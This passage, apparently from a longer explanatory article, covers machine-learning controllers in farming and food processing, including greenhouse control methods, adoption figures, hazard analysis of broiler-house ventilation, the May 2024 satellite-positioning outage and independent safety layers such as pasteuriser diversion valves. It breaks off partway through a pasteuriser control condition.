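# Machine-learning controllers in food production: reliability, misuse and assurance

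## What learned controllers do in food production

A learned controller is a system whose control decisions depend on a model fitted to data. In food production, such systems advise growers when to irrigate, choose greenhouse temperatures and aim spray nozzles at weeds. Some move equipment directly, while others set the targets that ordinary equipment follows. They work alongside many older automatic devices, such as thermostats, timers and float valves, which do not use fitted models.

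An engineer can read a thermostat's rule and work out what it will do at any temperature, but nobody can do that by inspecting a large fitted model. Confidence that the model is fit to run therefore has to come mostly from tests and from the limits that engineers place around it.

### One greenhouse vent

Control engineers describe automation as a loop, such as the one that operates a greenhouse roof vent. A sensor among the plants measures the air temperature, and the grower sets a target, say 24 °C. A controller compares the two and calculates how far the vent should open, and an actuator, in this case an electric motor, moves it. Suppose the controller opens the vent 20% for each degree above the target. At 26 °C, it opens the vent to 40%. Warm air escapes, the temperature drops to 25 °C, and the controller then reduces the opening to 20%. The loop repeats all day, and the grower intervenes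 only to change the target.

Real control loops usually also limit how far a device can move in one step. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated tomato greenhouse where the vent's position ranges from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open) and can change by at most 0.1 per step, so a closed vent needs four steps to reach 40%. The controller also adjusts boiler heat, LED lighting, carbon dioxide injection and two screens. These controls interact. Opening the vent to shed heat, for example, also lets out carbon dioxide that the grower has paid to inject. Separate rules for each control can therefore work against one another even when each is sensible on its own, which is much of the appeal of a controller that plans for the whole greenhouse.

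A control loop can also do damage when its software works as designed. If the sensor reads three degrees low, the vent stays shut at a true 27 °C and the crop overheats. A learned controller is vulnerable to the same sensor errors and has other weaknesses of its own.

### How a controller chooses its next move

The vent above follows a fixed rule that someone wrote down and others can check. Even elaborate fixed rules, with corrections for wind, rain and time of day, remain readable. Their weakness is that they mostly react to present conditions and ignore what the crop will be worth in six weeks.

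Model predictive control (MPC) looks ahead. The controller contains a model of the process and, at each step, searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. It carries out only the first action, measures again and repeats the search. Van Laatum and colleagues write the greenhouse version as

$$\max_{u(0),\dots,u(T-1)} \; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r\big(x(t),x(t+1),u(t)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x(t+1)=f\big(x(t),u(t),d(t)\big),\quad u_{\min}\le u(t)\le u_{\max},\quad |u(t)-u(t-1)|\le \delta u_{\max}$$

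Here $x$ is the state of the greenhouse and crop, $u$ the actuator settings, $d$ the weather and $f$ the model that predicts the next state. The reward $r$ is fruit revenue minus operating costs, with a penalty when the climate leaves its permitted range. The last two conditions limit how far and how fast each actuator may move, with $\delta$ set at 0.1.

The formula contains no fixed target temperature. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2025) argues that holding temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide steady wastes money because the most profitable levels keep changing. The drawback is that the controller takes account of a safety limit only if somebody has written it into the constraints or the penalty. Greenhouse air changes within minutes, but a tomato takes 40 to 60 days to develop. Van Laatum and colleagues note that no computer can solve the problem over such a long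 period while the greenhouse runs, at least with a detailed model. A controller that plans only an hour ahead may save on heating today and lose fruit next month. Model predictive control (MPC) built purely on physical equations is not a learned controller, but it becomes one when some or all of its model comes from data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does most of its computing before deployment. The software repeatedly tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. In greenhouse work, this training usually takes place in a simulator. It produces a policy, a function that turns measurements directly into actions. In use, the policy responds almost instantly and can account for consequences weeks away. But RL normally treats limits as penalties, so a policy may learn to violate a limit when the expected reward outweighs the penalty. It may also perform worse in weather unlike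 the weather it trained on. In single-day simulations, a hybrid of RL and model predictive control by van Laatum and colleagues outperformed either method alone on 25 weather records not used in training.

A perception model turns a camera image or another signal into a label or a position, and a controller acts on the result. In a weed sprayer, a neural network may label a plant as a weed, and a fixed rule may then open the nozzle above it. The whole machine is a learned controller, even though the rule is not learned, because mislabelling a crop plant as a weed sends herbicide onto the crop.

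OECD's *AI in agriculture*, a review of uptake in the European Union, points out that current machine-learning methods often pick up correlations but struggle with causes. This weakness affects any controller built from historical records, because correlations can be enough for forecasting but may not be enough for control. Suppose that in past records the crop grew fastest on days when the vents were open, because those days were sunny. A model that learned this pattern and opened the vents on a dull day to promote growth would chill the plants. Training in a simulator avoids this problem, since the model learns from the effects of its own actions, but only as far as the simulator resembles the greenhouse.

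### Advice, targets and direct actuation

How much authority a controller has is separate from how it makes decisions. The same irrigation model could be given any of three degrees of authority. It could advise the grower that a field needs 12 mm of water tonight, set the soil moisture target that an existing valve controller then maintains, or actuate directly by opening the valve.

When a model only gives advice, a person decides whether to act on it, but that person is a safeguard only if they have the time and information to disagree. A grower who has accepted every recommendation for two seasons has in practice handed over control. When a model sets targets for an older controller, the risk can look smaller than it is, because the equipment will carry out a bad target as efficiently as a good one. This arrangement does make limits easy to add, since the older controller can reject any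 target outside a fixed range.

Some tasks require the controller to operate equipment directly. A sprayer moving across a field, for example, has a fraction of a second to open a nozzle. Milking robots are the most complete example of direct control in farming. *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026) describes the sequence in a "box" robot. A sensor on the cow's collar opens the stall if she is due for milking. The robot cleans her teats and gives her some feed, locates the udder by laser, ultrasound or a similar method, and attaches four cups one after another with a robotic arm. Sensors record yield and signs of milk quality such as temperature and conductivity. The cups then detach, the robot disinfects the teats, and a gate directs the cow according to her management plan. Much of this needs only fixed rules. Robots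 that use machine learning are more likely to use it to find the teats or flag abnormal milk.

### What is in commercial use

Official statistics count machines but seldom show which ones contain a learned model. The OECD review found little research on AI adoption in European farming and concluded that AI is hard to separate from the other digital tools sold with it. USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025), the source of the broadest American figure, reports that 22% of US farms used precision agriculture in 2025, down from 27% in 2023. The drop is a reason not to assume steady growth, but it reveals little about any single technology because the survey question groups satellite guidance, drones, electronic tags and robotic milking together.

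More specific counts exist for crops and dairy. The crop figures below are US Department of Agriculture (USDA) data reported by two trade outlets, WLJ (*Precision ag use increases with farm size*, 2025) and Agriculture Dive.

| Technology | Adoption | Place and year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autosteering | 52% of midsize farms, 70% of large crop farms | United States, 2023 | WLJ |
| Autosteering | 9% of small farms | United States, same USDA report | Agriculture Dive |
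| Box milking robots | 3% of dairy farms, 6% of milk | United States, 2021 | McFadden and Raff |
| Computerized milking, not fully robotic | 13% of dairy farms, 45% of milk | United States, 2021 | McFadden and Raff |
| Computerized feed delivery | 10% of dairy farms, 52% of milk | United States, 2021 | McFadden and Raff |
| Farm robots | 1.7% of farms, up from 0.7% in 2020 | Hungary, 2023 | OECD |

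Autosteering is the most common technology in the table, but it probably relies the least on machine learning. A satellite receiver gives the tractor's position and a conventional controller steers it back to a planned line, so the 70% figure does not measure the use of learned controllers. Sprayers that recognise weeds do depend on perception models. Manufacturers sell these sprayers, but independent counts of them are harder to find. The OECD review mentions an EU-funded sprayer project's aim of cutting herbicide use by 40%, which is not a measured result.

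European sources appear to disagree about how common milking robots are. EU CAP Network (2025), which supports the EU's farm policy, describes automated milking as widely adopted in livestock farming and says arable farms have been slower to take up robots. Red PAC's *The report on the digitalization of agriculture in Europe reveals inequalities* calls the use of automatic milking marginal, summarising a survey report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The state of digitalisation in EU agriculture*. The sample probably explains much of the difference. According to Interreg Central Europe's *The State of Digitalisation in EU Agriculture* (2025), the survey covered 1,444 farms in nine countries in 2024. It did not include the Netherlands, Denmark or Sweden, which all have many robotic dairies. The frequently repeated figure that robots would milk around half of northwest Europe's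 dairy herd by 2025 is a projection published in 2022, not a count.

American dairies have been slower to adopt milking robots, and farm size is a large part of the reason. The USDA Economic Research Service explains that farms with fewer than 50 cows rely on unpaid family labour, so a robot saves them little cash, while the largest would have to rebuild milking parlours that already run at low labour cost. Adoption also varies more than the 3% in the table shows. Informa Markets' *USDA*, a trade report on the department's wider farm survey, gives 19% for large-scale farms that produce milk. McFadden and Raff counted a different group of farms, so the two figures do not form a trend.

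Irrigation models appear to be used mostly for advice. The largest European example in the OECD review is a drought decision-support system that is still in development and involves more than 1,200 farmers in six countries. Companies in Italy and Spain sell irrigation systems that do more than give advice, but the companies themselves wrote most of the published descriptions.

Commercial greenhouses generally use climate computers that follow fixed rules to meet the grower's targets. Some companies now sell learned systems that choose those targets, but there is little independent evidence of how many growers use them. Reinforcement learning (RL) is at an earlier stage. Researchers have run a few experiments in real greenhouses, but most of the work has been in simulation. Van Laatum and colleagues say that earlier hybrids of RL and model predictive control were tested only on small lettuce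 models and in a narrow range of weather.

The evidence is thinnest for livestock ventilation and processing lines. Fans and air inlets in poultry and pig houses have long run on thermostats and staged rules. The USDA's precision-agriculture question does not list ventilation among its examples, and McFadden and Raff do not include it in the ten dairy technologies they study, so neither source can show how many livestock houses use a learned controller. Farm surveys do not cover factories. The OECD review lists automated sorting by product quality and the monitoring of stored produce as applications, but gives no adoption figures. Sorting by camera is a perception task whose output directly drives an actuator. Ovens, chillers and pasteurisers have traditionally used fixed-rule control loops. Anyone offered a learned controller for a broiler house or a cooking line should ask for test results,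 because public adoption data are unlikely to help them judge it.

### What makes a use safety-relevant

A controller is safety-relevant if its failure could seriously harm people near the machines, people who eat the food, animals and crops (and so the food supply), or the environment. A single sprayer can harm all four. It can hit a worker at the edge of the field, leave excess residue on a lettuce, kill the crop and contaminate a stream. A ventilation controller in a poultry house mainly threatens the birds, but it can harm many at once. A yield forecast that a farmer uses only to negotiate a sales contract puts little at risk except money. Governments class food as critical infrastructure partly because the public depends on its supply.

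A characteristic cause of failure in learned controllers is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. A hotter summer, a new tomato variety or a dirty camera lens can cause it.

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a weed detector is well calibrated, then among the plants it labels with 90% confidence, nine in ten really are weeds. Distribution shift can break that agreement without any visible sign, because the stated confidence may stay at 90% while accuracy falls. (Instrument calibration is a different job, in which a technician checks a thermometer or a flow meter against a reference.)

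A tool or dataset is dual-use if it serves food production but could also be used to cause harm deliberately. For instance, records of which farms run the same control software help a supplier send out repairs, but could also help an attacker pick targets.

### An early account of the risks

In 2022 Asaf Tzachor, of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and four co-authors published an early systematic analysis of the risks AI might pose to farming. AIhub's *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022) quotes Tzachor as saying that nobody seemed to have asked before whether rapid deployment carried risks. The analysis draws on the side effects of earlier farm technology and the behaviour of automated systems in other fields. It reports no case in which a learned controller injured someone or ruined a harvest.

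Machine learning in agriculture carries risks from incomplete data, narrow optimisation and unequal adoption. Agricultural datasets are often hard to find or combine, and they favour staples such as wheat and rice over crops like cassava and sorghum that matter to the poorest growers. A model built on these datasets may therefore give those growers bad advice. A system that maximises yield may damage soil or biodiversity because its objective leaves them out. Smallholders may miss the benefits or become locked into proprietary systems they do not fully understand.

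The remaining group of risks, those from deployment at scale, bears most directly on controllers. If many farms grow the same crop variety and rely on the same algorithms, one model error or one set of badly adjusted sensors could lead to over-fertilising across a whole region. This group also includes cyberattacks through shared platforms, and automated systems that interact faster than people can respond. The argument about shared errors is more persuasive, because it requires only identical software and conditions. The comparison with "flash crashes" in other fields is looser, because irrigation and fertilising usually take hours or days, although a sealed livestock house leaves much less time to respond.

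Tzachor and his co-authors propose remedies for data, design and deployment. They recommend common data standards and cooperatives through which farmers control what they share. For design, they want ecologists and rural anthropologists involved from the start, codes of conduct that put ecological integrity ahead of yield, and institutions that can impose a moratorium on high-risk systems. They also propose "digital sandboxes", supervised sites where developers can test machines at low risk before a staged release, and cite the Hands Free Hectare at Harper Adams University in England as a working example. Finally, they ask developers to share anonymised data on failed deployments. Their own analysis lacked a record of such failures, and this data would begin to provide one.

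## Working out what a controller can harm, and how fast

A hazard analysis for a controller starts with what people could lose and works back to the commands that could cause the loss. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), suits learned controllers because the analyst doesn't need to understand the inside of the fitted model. The analyst identifies the dangerous commands before asking what could lead the controller to issue them. Engineers can use STPA during design or on a system that is already running.

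### From losses to wrong commands

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the analysis into four steps, shown here for a learned model that controls the fans in a broiler house, where chickens are raised for meat.

1. Name the losses and hazards, and draw the system boundary. The losses might be dead birds, an injured worker or unsafe meat. A hazard is a condition that can lead to a loss, such as air too hot for the birds. The boundary should take in the standby generator and the grower's phone as well as the fans.
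2. Draw the control structure. The grower sets limits, the model chooses targets, the house controller drives fans, inlets, heaters and cooling pads, and sensors report back.
3. For each command, list the ways it could be unsafe. There are four: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or holds it too long.
4. For each unsafe command, find the scenarios that could produce it.

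The third step produces a table. A few rows for the broiler house might look like this:

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Fans stay off while the house heats up | Birds overheat |
| Harmful | All the large fans run on a cold night in a house of chicks | Chicks chill |
| Out of order | Fans start before the air inlets open | Little fresh air enters |
| Held too long | Cooling pads stay wet after the air has become humid | The air is cooler, but birds shed less heat |

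An analyst could easily miss the last row. Cooling pads lower the air temperature by adding moisture, but birds lose much of their heat by evaporating water as they breathe. The Poultry Site's *Factors Influencing Bird Heat Production in Tunnel-ventilated Broiler Houses* (2015) reports University of Georgia measurements in commercial houses. At high air speeds and 24 to 29 °C, the birds' evaporative heat loss dropped rapidly once relative humidity rose above 85%. A controller that monitors only temperature would record an improvement while the birds became less able to cool themselves.

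The four steps do not rank the results, so the analyst needs to score each result. The most important score is time to harm, the interval between a control failure and the first serious damage. Detectability is whether anything independent of the controller would reveal the failure within that time. Reversibility is how much of the damage anyone can undo.

A failed fan can be harder to detect than it seems, because a working fan may be off most of the time. University of Tennessee Institute of Agriculture (2025) describes the minimum ventilation that keeps air fresh for young chicks in cold weather. A timer controls the fans, not the temperature, and on day one it might run them for 30 seconds and leave them off for 270. A failed fan therefore looks the same as a working one for up to four and a half minutes.

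Keeping the scores separate is better than multiplying them into one number. If harm can occur before a person can get there, the protection has to be automatic. A slow harm that no instrument measures needs a new measurement, because a faster alarm on the existing sensors would not detect it.

### How controllers come to give wrong commands

*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists causes for the fourth step, including missing or delayed feedback, inaccurate sensors, conflicting commands from another controller and disturbances outside the expected range. Another is an error in the process model, which is the controller's picture of the thing it controls. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) notes that accidents often happen when this picture is incorrect. A learned controller gets part of its picture from data, so distribution shift can also make that picture wrong.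 The cause can also lie outside the controller, when equipment fails to carry out a correct command.

A perception error is a wrong reading of an image or signal. Suppose a camera on a nut-sorting line labels a mouldy kernel as sound. The ejector, following its rule, lets the kernel through into the bag. Nothing on the line shows the error, so the plant learns of it only if somebody tests samples of the finished product.

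Drift and fouling act more slowly. A temperature sensor can drift by a fraction of a degree each month, and a coating of dust can delay its response. Fouling also affects the equipment a controller commands. According to Mississippi State University Extension's *Prepare broiler houses for summer weather*, numerous field studies have found that dirty fan shutters can cut airflow by as much as 30%. A controller using a model fitted to data from clean fans would then command full ventilation, get 70% of it and underestimate how quickly the house will warm.

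A controller with a badly chosen objective can do harm even when every sensor and fan works. *Algorithm for Autonomous Management of a Poultry Farm by a Cyber-Physical System* describes minimum ventilation as a balance between clean air and the cost of heating. If a controller's reward counts only fuel and temperature, and the house has no ammonia sensor, running the fans less will always score well, even though the birds breathe in more ammonia.

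An older experiment on brooding temperature, the warmth that growers provide for young chicks, suggests how such a controller could mislead its owner. Deaton and colleagues published the work, which involved no learned controller, in 1996, and University of Georgia (2006) summarises it. They raised male broilers on four temperature schedules. On the warmest, which started at 35 °C, 2.3% of the birds had died by six weeks. On the coolest, which started at about 27 °C, 4.8% had died, and cases of ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, had tripled. Deaths on the two schedules in between were 3.1% and 1.7%, with no steady trend. A controller that lowered the temperature a little with each flock might therefore cause no apparent harm for several flocks and then double the deaths. The yield-maximising system that Tzachor and his co-authors warned of would cause harm more slowly, for instance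 by polluting water with excess nitrogen.

Loss of power stops the fans. Loss of communications is less obvious, because a model on a remote server can drop out while the equipment in the house keeps running on its last targets, which may suit the cool of the morning but not the afternoon. Ransomware can have the same effect. Gaps in data are also common enough that a controller needs a stated rule for what to do when its inputs disappear. *Preliminary Evaluation of an Advanced Ventilation-Control Algorithm to Optimise Microclimate* reports a trial in commercial broiler houses in which the temperature record for the first 20 days is missing two days in one building and four in the other.

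Each of these failures can also affect many sites at once. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that disables many machines or sites, such as a faulty software update that fifty farms install on the same night. Analysing one house at a time will miss it, because each farm's backup (a neighbour, a repair technician, a hired generator) may be unable to serve all fifty farms together.

### A sealed poultry house with its fans stopped

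A modern broiler house depends on its fans to remove the heat that the birds produce. If the fans stop and the house is closed, that heat goes first into the air. Ignoring everything else it could warm, the air temperature $T$ rises at the rate

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{Q}{\rho\, c\, V}$$

where $Q$ is the birds' sensible heat output in watts, $\rho$ the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³), $c$ its specific heat (about 1,005 J/kg·°C) and $V$ the volume of the house. Sensible heat is the part that warms the air directly. The rest, latent heat, leaves the birds as water vapour.

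In a house of 6,300 m³, 25,000 birds that each give off 10 W of sensible heat produce 250,000 W in total. Warming the air by 1 °C takes about 7.6 million joules, so the temperature rises by 0.033 °C a second, or about 2 °C a minute.

Published figures support those inputs. Alabama Extension's *Stop the Economic Drain of Catastrophic Losses in the Poultry Industry* (2020) takes as an average house one that measures 40 by 500 feet and holds 24,000 birds, which grow to 6.5 pounds (2.95 kg). With an average ceiling height of 3.4 m, which is an assumption, its volume is about 6,300 m³. For the birds' heat, Aarnink, in *Heat and moisture production in growing-finishing pigs and broilers*, reviews standard formulas that an international working group issued in 2002:

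$$Q_{\text{total}}=10.62\,m^{0.75}$$

$$Q_{\text{sensible}}=0.61\,\big[1000+20(20-T)-0.228\,T^2\big]\,\frac{Q_{\text{total}}}{1000}$$

Here $m$ is the bird's weight in kilograms. The first formula gives a total heat output of 23.9 W for a 2.95 kg bird. Aarnink found that this formula overestimates measurements in test chambers by 11.3% on average, and correcting for that lowers the figure to about 21.5 W. At 25 °C, the second formula gives 46% of that as sensible heat, or 9.9 W. The 24,000 birds then warm the air by 1.9 °C a minute, very close to the estimate from round numbers.

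The real rise should be slower because the litter, walls and equipment absorb heat, and some air leaks in and out. The share of the birds' heat that is sensible also falls as the air warms, to 36% at 30 °C and 26% at 35 °C. With that change alone, warming from 25 to 36 °C takes about eight minutes instead of six. If the litter and structure also absorbed half the heat, it would take about sixteen. Sunshine and motors add only a little heat, since in the Georgia measurements the birds accounted for 97% of the heat in a house in typical hot summer conditions. The 2 °C a minute is therefore an upper bound for a flock at its average heat output. The formulas give daily averages, which an active flock at midday could exceed for a while.

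A slower temperature rise protects the birds less than its rate suggests, because humidity still builds up. At 25 °C, their latent heat loss adds about 7 kg of water vapour to the house every minute, or 1.1 g per cubic metre. Air at 25 °C and 60% relative humidity can take up only about 9 g more per cubic metre. If the structure somehow held the air at 25 °C, the air would be saturated within about nine minutes, and the birds would lose most of their ability to cool themselves by evaporation.

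How long the birds then survive is less certain. University of Kentucky's *Emergency Ventilation* puts survival at only 20 to 30 minutes above 97 °F (36 °C) in still air. Mississippi State University Extension warns that a midday power cut can kill birds within 15 to 30 minutes. Both figures come from advice to growers, not experiments. In a chamber experiment by Tao and colleagues, described in *Poultry Preslaughter Operations in Hot Environments*, 46-day-old broilers in humid, almost still air at 35 °C took longer, between 1.5 and 4 hours, to develop hyperthermia. But the chamber stayed at 35 °C, whereas a sealed house keeps warming past that point. In the same experiment, air moving at 0.7 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s kept the exposure from being lethal. When the fans stop, the birds lose that protection and their fresh air at once.

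Good statistics on how quickly growers respond to alarms are hard to find, so each farm has to work out its own response time. Suppose the alarm sounds at 29 °C, which the air reaches a little over two minutes after the fans stop. The grower takes a minute to notice the call, ten to reach the farm and five to find the fault and start the generator. By then the fans have been off for about 18 minutes, and the air could have been above 36 °C for ten of them. Most of the flock may still be alive according to Kentucky's figure, but birds may already be dying according to Mississippi's. A grower who lives half an hour away will probably lose the flock on either figure.

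A phone alarm cannot be the only protection for a full house in hot weather. The Kentucky guidance describes equipment that works without anyone present: a generator that starts automatically when the power fails or, in naturally ventilated buildings, side curtains that drop automatically. An electromagnet that holds a curtain up releases it when the power fails, which opens the house. Mississippi State University Extension says that some growers trust their alarms too much and do not watch their houses closely.

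### Recorded losses of livestock

Alabama Extension's publication gives an unusually detailed count of sudden poultry deaths at several complexes over two years. It includes every event, other than disease, that killed several hundred or more birds at once. The total was 1,381,622 birds, or about 57 full houses. Problems with generators and the switches that connect them caused 45% of the losses. Other causes were alarms that failed or were set wrongly, backups to the house controller that did not work as expected, other avoidable mistakes, and unpreventable events such as fires and storms. One grower forgot to turn the water back on after placing a flock, and 2,500 birds died of dehydration.

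The publication does not mention a learned component in any of these losses. Its categories still matter to anyone planning to install one, because a better ventilation model would not help if the generator failed to start. For many farms, an annual generator service will prevent more deaths than a better controller. The service cost about $850, while losing one house cost the grower $9,360 in pay.

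The count also gives a rough base rate. The complexes had about 300 million square feet of housing, or 15,000 average houses, so they lost about one house in 260 over two years. A supplier's report of a year without incident in ten houses is therefore very little evidence about catastrophic failure, since ten ordinary houses would very probably have had no such loss either.

WATTAgNet's trade report *Poultry industry copes with record heat* likewise reports that extreme heat losses in modern houses happen only when the power and the backup both fail. It describes a farm in a utility's load management programme whose generator ran out of fuel when the farm needed it. The report does not mention a learned controller either, but one that ran the generator to save on electricity could also drain the tank unless its limits included a fuel reserve.

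### The geomagnetic storm of May 2024

The best-documented common-cause failure in farm automation occurred on 10 May 2024, when the strongest geomagnetic storm in 20 years disrupted satellite positioning across the American Midwest in the middle of corn planting. Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, explain that energetic particles stripped electrons from atoms in the upper atmosphere, which distorted the satellites' signals until some receivers lost them. Farms reported about four hours of degraded signals that afternoon and evening, with lingering effects over the next two days. Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* reports position errors of up to 70 m in central states.

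*How the sun threatens your nuts* reports that guided tractors veered off course, jolted and froze during a solar storm because their position signal failed. Autosteering mostly uses conventional control, and the storm does not appear to have caused any learned model to fail. But a learned controller that relied on the same signal would have been just as exposed.

The failure was hard to recognise from the cab. MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026) reports that many farmers suspected a mechanical fault until they talked to friends. Counting satellites would not have ruled out a GPS problem, because the disturbances caused large position errors even when enough satellites were available, according to NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*.

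Planting manually was harder than it had been before satellite guidance. Some planters could still sow with a person steering, but the rows came out crooked and the system that shuts off individual rows to avoid double seeding did not work. One Minnesota farmer told MPR News that her machine has no manual setting for planting. Griffin and colleagues point out that planters have become much wider, partly because satellite guidance removed the need for the physical row markers that had helped operators steer by eye.

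During the storm, farmers reported more trouble with receivers that took their corrections from a single radio tower, or from the free service built for aviation, than with receivers that used paid satellite services or networks of ground stations. John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* emphasizes the age of the receiver. Either way, the damage was probably smaller because farms used different equipment.

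Griffin and colleagues estimate the cost with a model, not a survey of losses. For one farm, the calculation is

$$\text{loss}=\text{yield penalty per acre}\times\text{acres planted per hour}\times\text{hours lost}\times\text{price}$$

An average Illinois field yields 203 bushels an acre. Corn planted in the week of the storm could reach 98% of its potential yield, but corn planted three weeks later could reach only 74%, or 48.7 bushels an acre less. A 16-row planter covers 21.2 acres an hour, so a four-hour outage delays planting on 84.8 acres. At $4 a bushel, the farm loses $16,526 if those acres are planted three weeks late, or $2,754 if the farmer catches up within a week.

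Nobody knows how many farms were affected, so Griffin and colleagues assume that between 25% and 75% of the 158,315 farms with satellite guidance in 12 states had a vulnerable correction service. Multiplying those numbers by their estimates of the loss per farm gives a total of $69.6 million to $1.7 billion, a 24-fold range. The top figure requires three-quarters of the farms to have planted all the displaced acres three weeks late. Planting across the region had caught up with its long-term average about two weeks after the storm, so a three-week delay seems unlikely for most farms. However, Griffin and colleagues argue that hours lost in May still delay when each farm finishes.

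News reports give single figures with more confidence than the method allows. Terry Griffin, an economist at Kansas State University, traces the widely repeated $500 million to an initial assessment. *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* (Klaudt, 2025) gives $565 million, and MPR News gives more than $1 billion. These reports all draw on Griffin, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. MPR News also reports an average loss of $17,000 per farm, which matches the top of the modelled range for Illinois. Experts told MPR News in June 2026 that there had been no widespread upgrades since the storm to prevent a repeat.

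### Time to harm compared

Ventilation and planting show how much the available time depends on the process. *Here are eight ways we can feed ourselves* (2026), an opinion article by the engineer Joshua Pearce in Økologisk Nu, lists the effects of a long power cut in order. Housed livestock start to die within hours in hot weather, milk and meat spoil within days, and irrigation fails later. In a single sealed house at full stocking, animals start to die sooner than that. In the table below, the ventilation row uses the figures above, and the tractor row uses the planting speed that Griffin and colleagues assume, 6.25 mph (2.8 m/s). The other rows are estimates based on how each process works.

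| Process and failure | Time to harm | What could reveal it in time | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving tractor drives towards a person 5 m away | Under 2 seconds | An obstacle sensor, or an operator already watching | No |
| Sprayer opens a nozzle over the wrong plant | A fraction of a second, though symptoms may take days to appear | Very little | No |
| Pasteuriser underheats milk | Seconds for the milk to pass through, and days until someone falls ill | A thermometer where the milk leaves the heated section | Yes, until the milk leaves the plant |
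| Fans stop in a full poultry house in hot weather | About 15 to 30 minutes | A temperature or power alarm independent of the controller | No |
| Irrigation stops | Hours in a greenhouse without soil, days in most fields | A flow meter or soil moisture sensor | Partly, if water returns before the crop wilts badly |

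## Deciding how much authority to give the learned part

A person or a device can prevent harm only by noticing a failure, choosing a response and carrying it out before the damage begins:

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{choose}}+t_{\text{act}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

A grower can usually meet that condition for field irrigation but never for a spray nozzle, so designers should set authority for each command, not for the whole machine. For example, a greenhouse model might be allowed to set the night's heating target but have no access to the frost protection.

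### Four levels of authority

The learned part has the least authority when it only gives advice. This suits slow processes in which a person can check the advice against something other than the model, for instance by digging up a handful of soil. But if the model crashes, a grower who waits for it to recommend watering will take the lack of a message to mean that the field is wet enough. Sending a message every day, even when it is only "no water needed", prevents this mistake.

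A model with more authority sets targets within fixed bounds, such as a greenhouse heating target from 16 to 22 °C. Much of the financial gain comes from choosing good targets, and an engineer can test how the greenhouse behaves across the permitted range without understanding the model. This level of authority suits processes in which a bad but permitted target takes hours to do damage. Each target needs an expiry time, so that the climate computer returns to the grower's own schedule if no new target arrives within, say, 30 minutes.

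Direct control beneath an independent safety layer lets the model operate the equipment while a separate, simpler mechanism can take over from it. Designers need this arrangement when adjusting targets is too slow, or when the benefit comes from coordinating several devices at once. The safety layer protects against mistakes that it can detect and correct before they cause harm. Mistakes it cannot detect can still do damage, so the protection is only as complete as the hazard analysis behind it.

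Direct control alone, with no second device checking the commands, is the cheapest arrangement and never stops production with a false alarm. It is reasonable where the worst possible command does little damage, as in a machine that grades sound apples by colour. A weed sprayer is harder to protect because a second device has no time to veto each nozzle command. But a simple meter can shut the sprayer down once it has used more herbicide per hectare than any real infestation would need. The shutdown would come too late for the first plants sprayed by mistake, but it could save most of the field.

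### How a safety layer works

When a learned controller runs the fans in a full broiler house in summer, the first part of the safety layer is a separate temperature probe with its own power supply and no connection to the controller. If both systems relied on one probe and it read five degrees low, both would leave the fans off.

The probe feeds a rule that anyone can test, such as "above 32 °C for ten seconds, take control". A technician can warm the probe by hand and check that the fans start. This also tests the relay, wiring and motors, which a software-only test would miss.

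The trigger has to leave room for everything that happens after it:

$$T_{\text{trigger}}\le T_{\text{danger}}-R\,t_{\text{response}}-e$$

Here $R$ is the fastest likely rate of warming, $t_{\text{response}}$ is the time between the temperature reaching the trigger and the air starting to move, and $e$ is the probe's largest expected error. Suppose the danger begins at 36 °C, the house warms at the 2 °C a minute calculated earlier for a sealed house, the generator and fans need 90 seconds, and the probe may be off by 1 °C. The trigger can then be no higher than 32 °C. A lower trigger would give more time but would interrupt normal operation more often, and staff who see frequent false alarms may disconnect the device.

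When the rule trips, the layer disconnects the learned controller and puts the house in a safe state, which here means all the fans on and the inlets open. A relay that needs current to keep the learned controller connected will also disconnect it if the layer loses power, so a broken cable turns the fans on instead of leaving the birds unprotected.

Returning control to the learned controller needs stricter conditions than taking it away. If the controller resumed as soon as the air fell below 32 °C, it might repeat its mistake, and the temperature would swing around the trigger all afternoon. Sensible conditions might be that the air has stayed below 28 °C for 15 minutes, two probes agree, and a person has recorded the cause. On a hot day the house may not meet these conditions until evening, which uses some extra electricity.

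After an override, the learned controller also has to restart from the equipment's actual positions. The greenhouse policies trained by van Laatum and colleagues take the previous actuator settings as input and calculate how much to change them. If such a policy resumed with the settings from before the override, it would calculate its next change from the wrong starting point.

### Milk pasteurisation as a detailed model

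Dairies relied on a safety layer of this kind long before anyone proposed a learned controller. In a continuous pasteuriser, a pump pushes milk through a heater and then a holding tube long enough to keep the milk hot for the required time, commonly 15 seconds at 72 °C. A thermometer measures the milk's temperature at the end of the tube. A flow-diversion valve then sends the milk forward for cooling and filling if it is hot enough, or back for reheating if it is not.

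The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Appendix D* gives criteria for a computer that operates this valve and the related pumps. In plants that use a magnetic flow meter to time the milk, the valve may send milk forward only while

$$(T>T_{\min})\;\wedge\;(\text{manual divert off})\;\wedge\;(0.05\,Q_{\max}<Q<Q_{\text{alarm}})\;\wedge\;(t>t_{\text{hold}})$$

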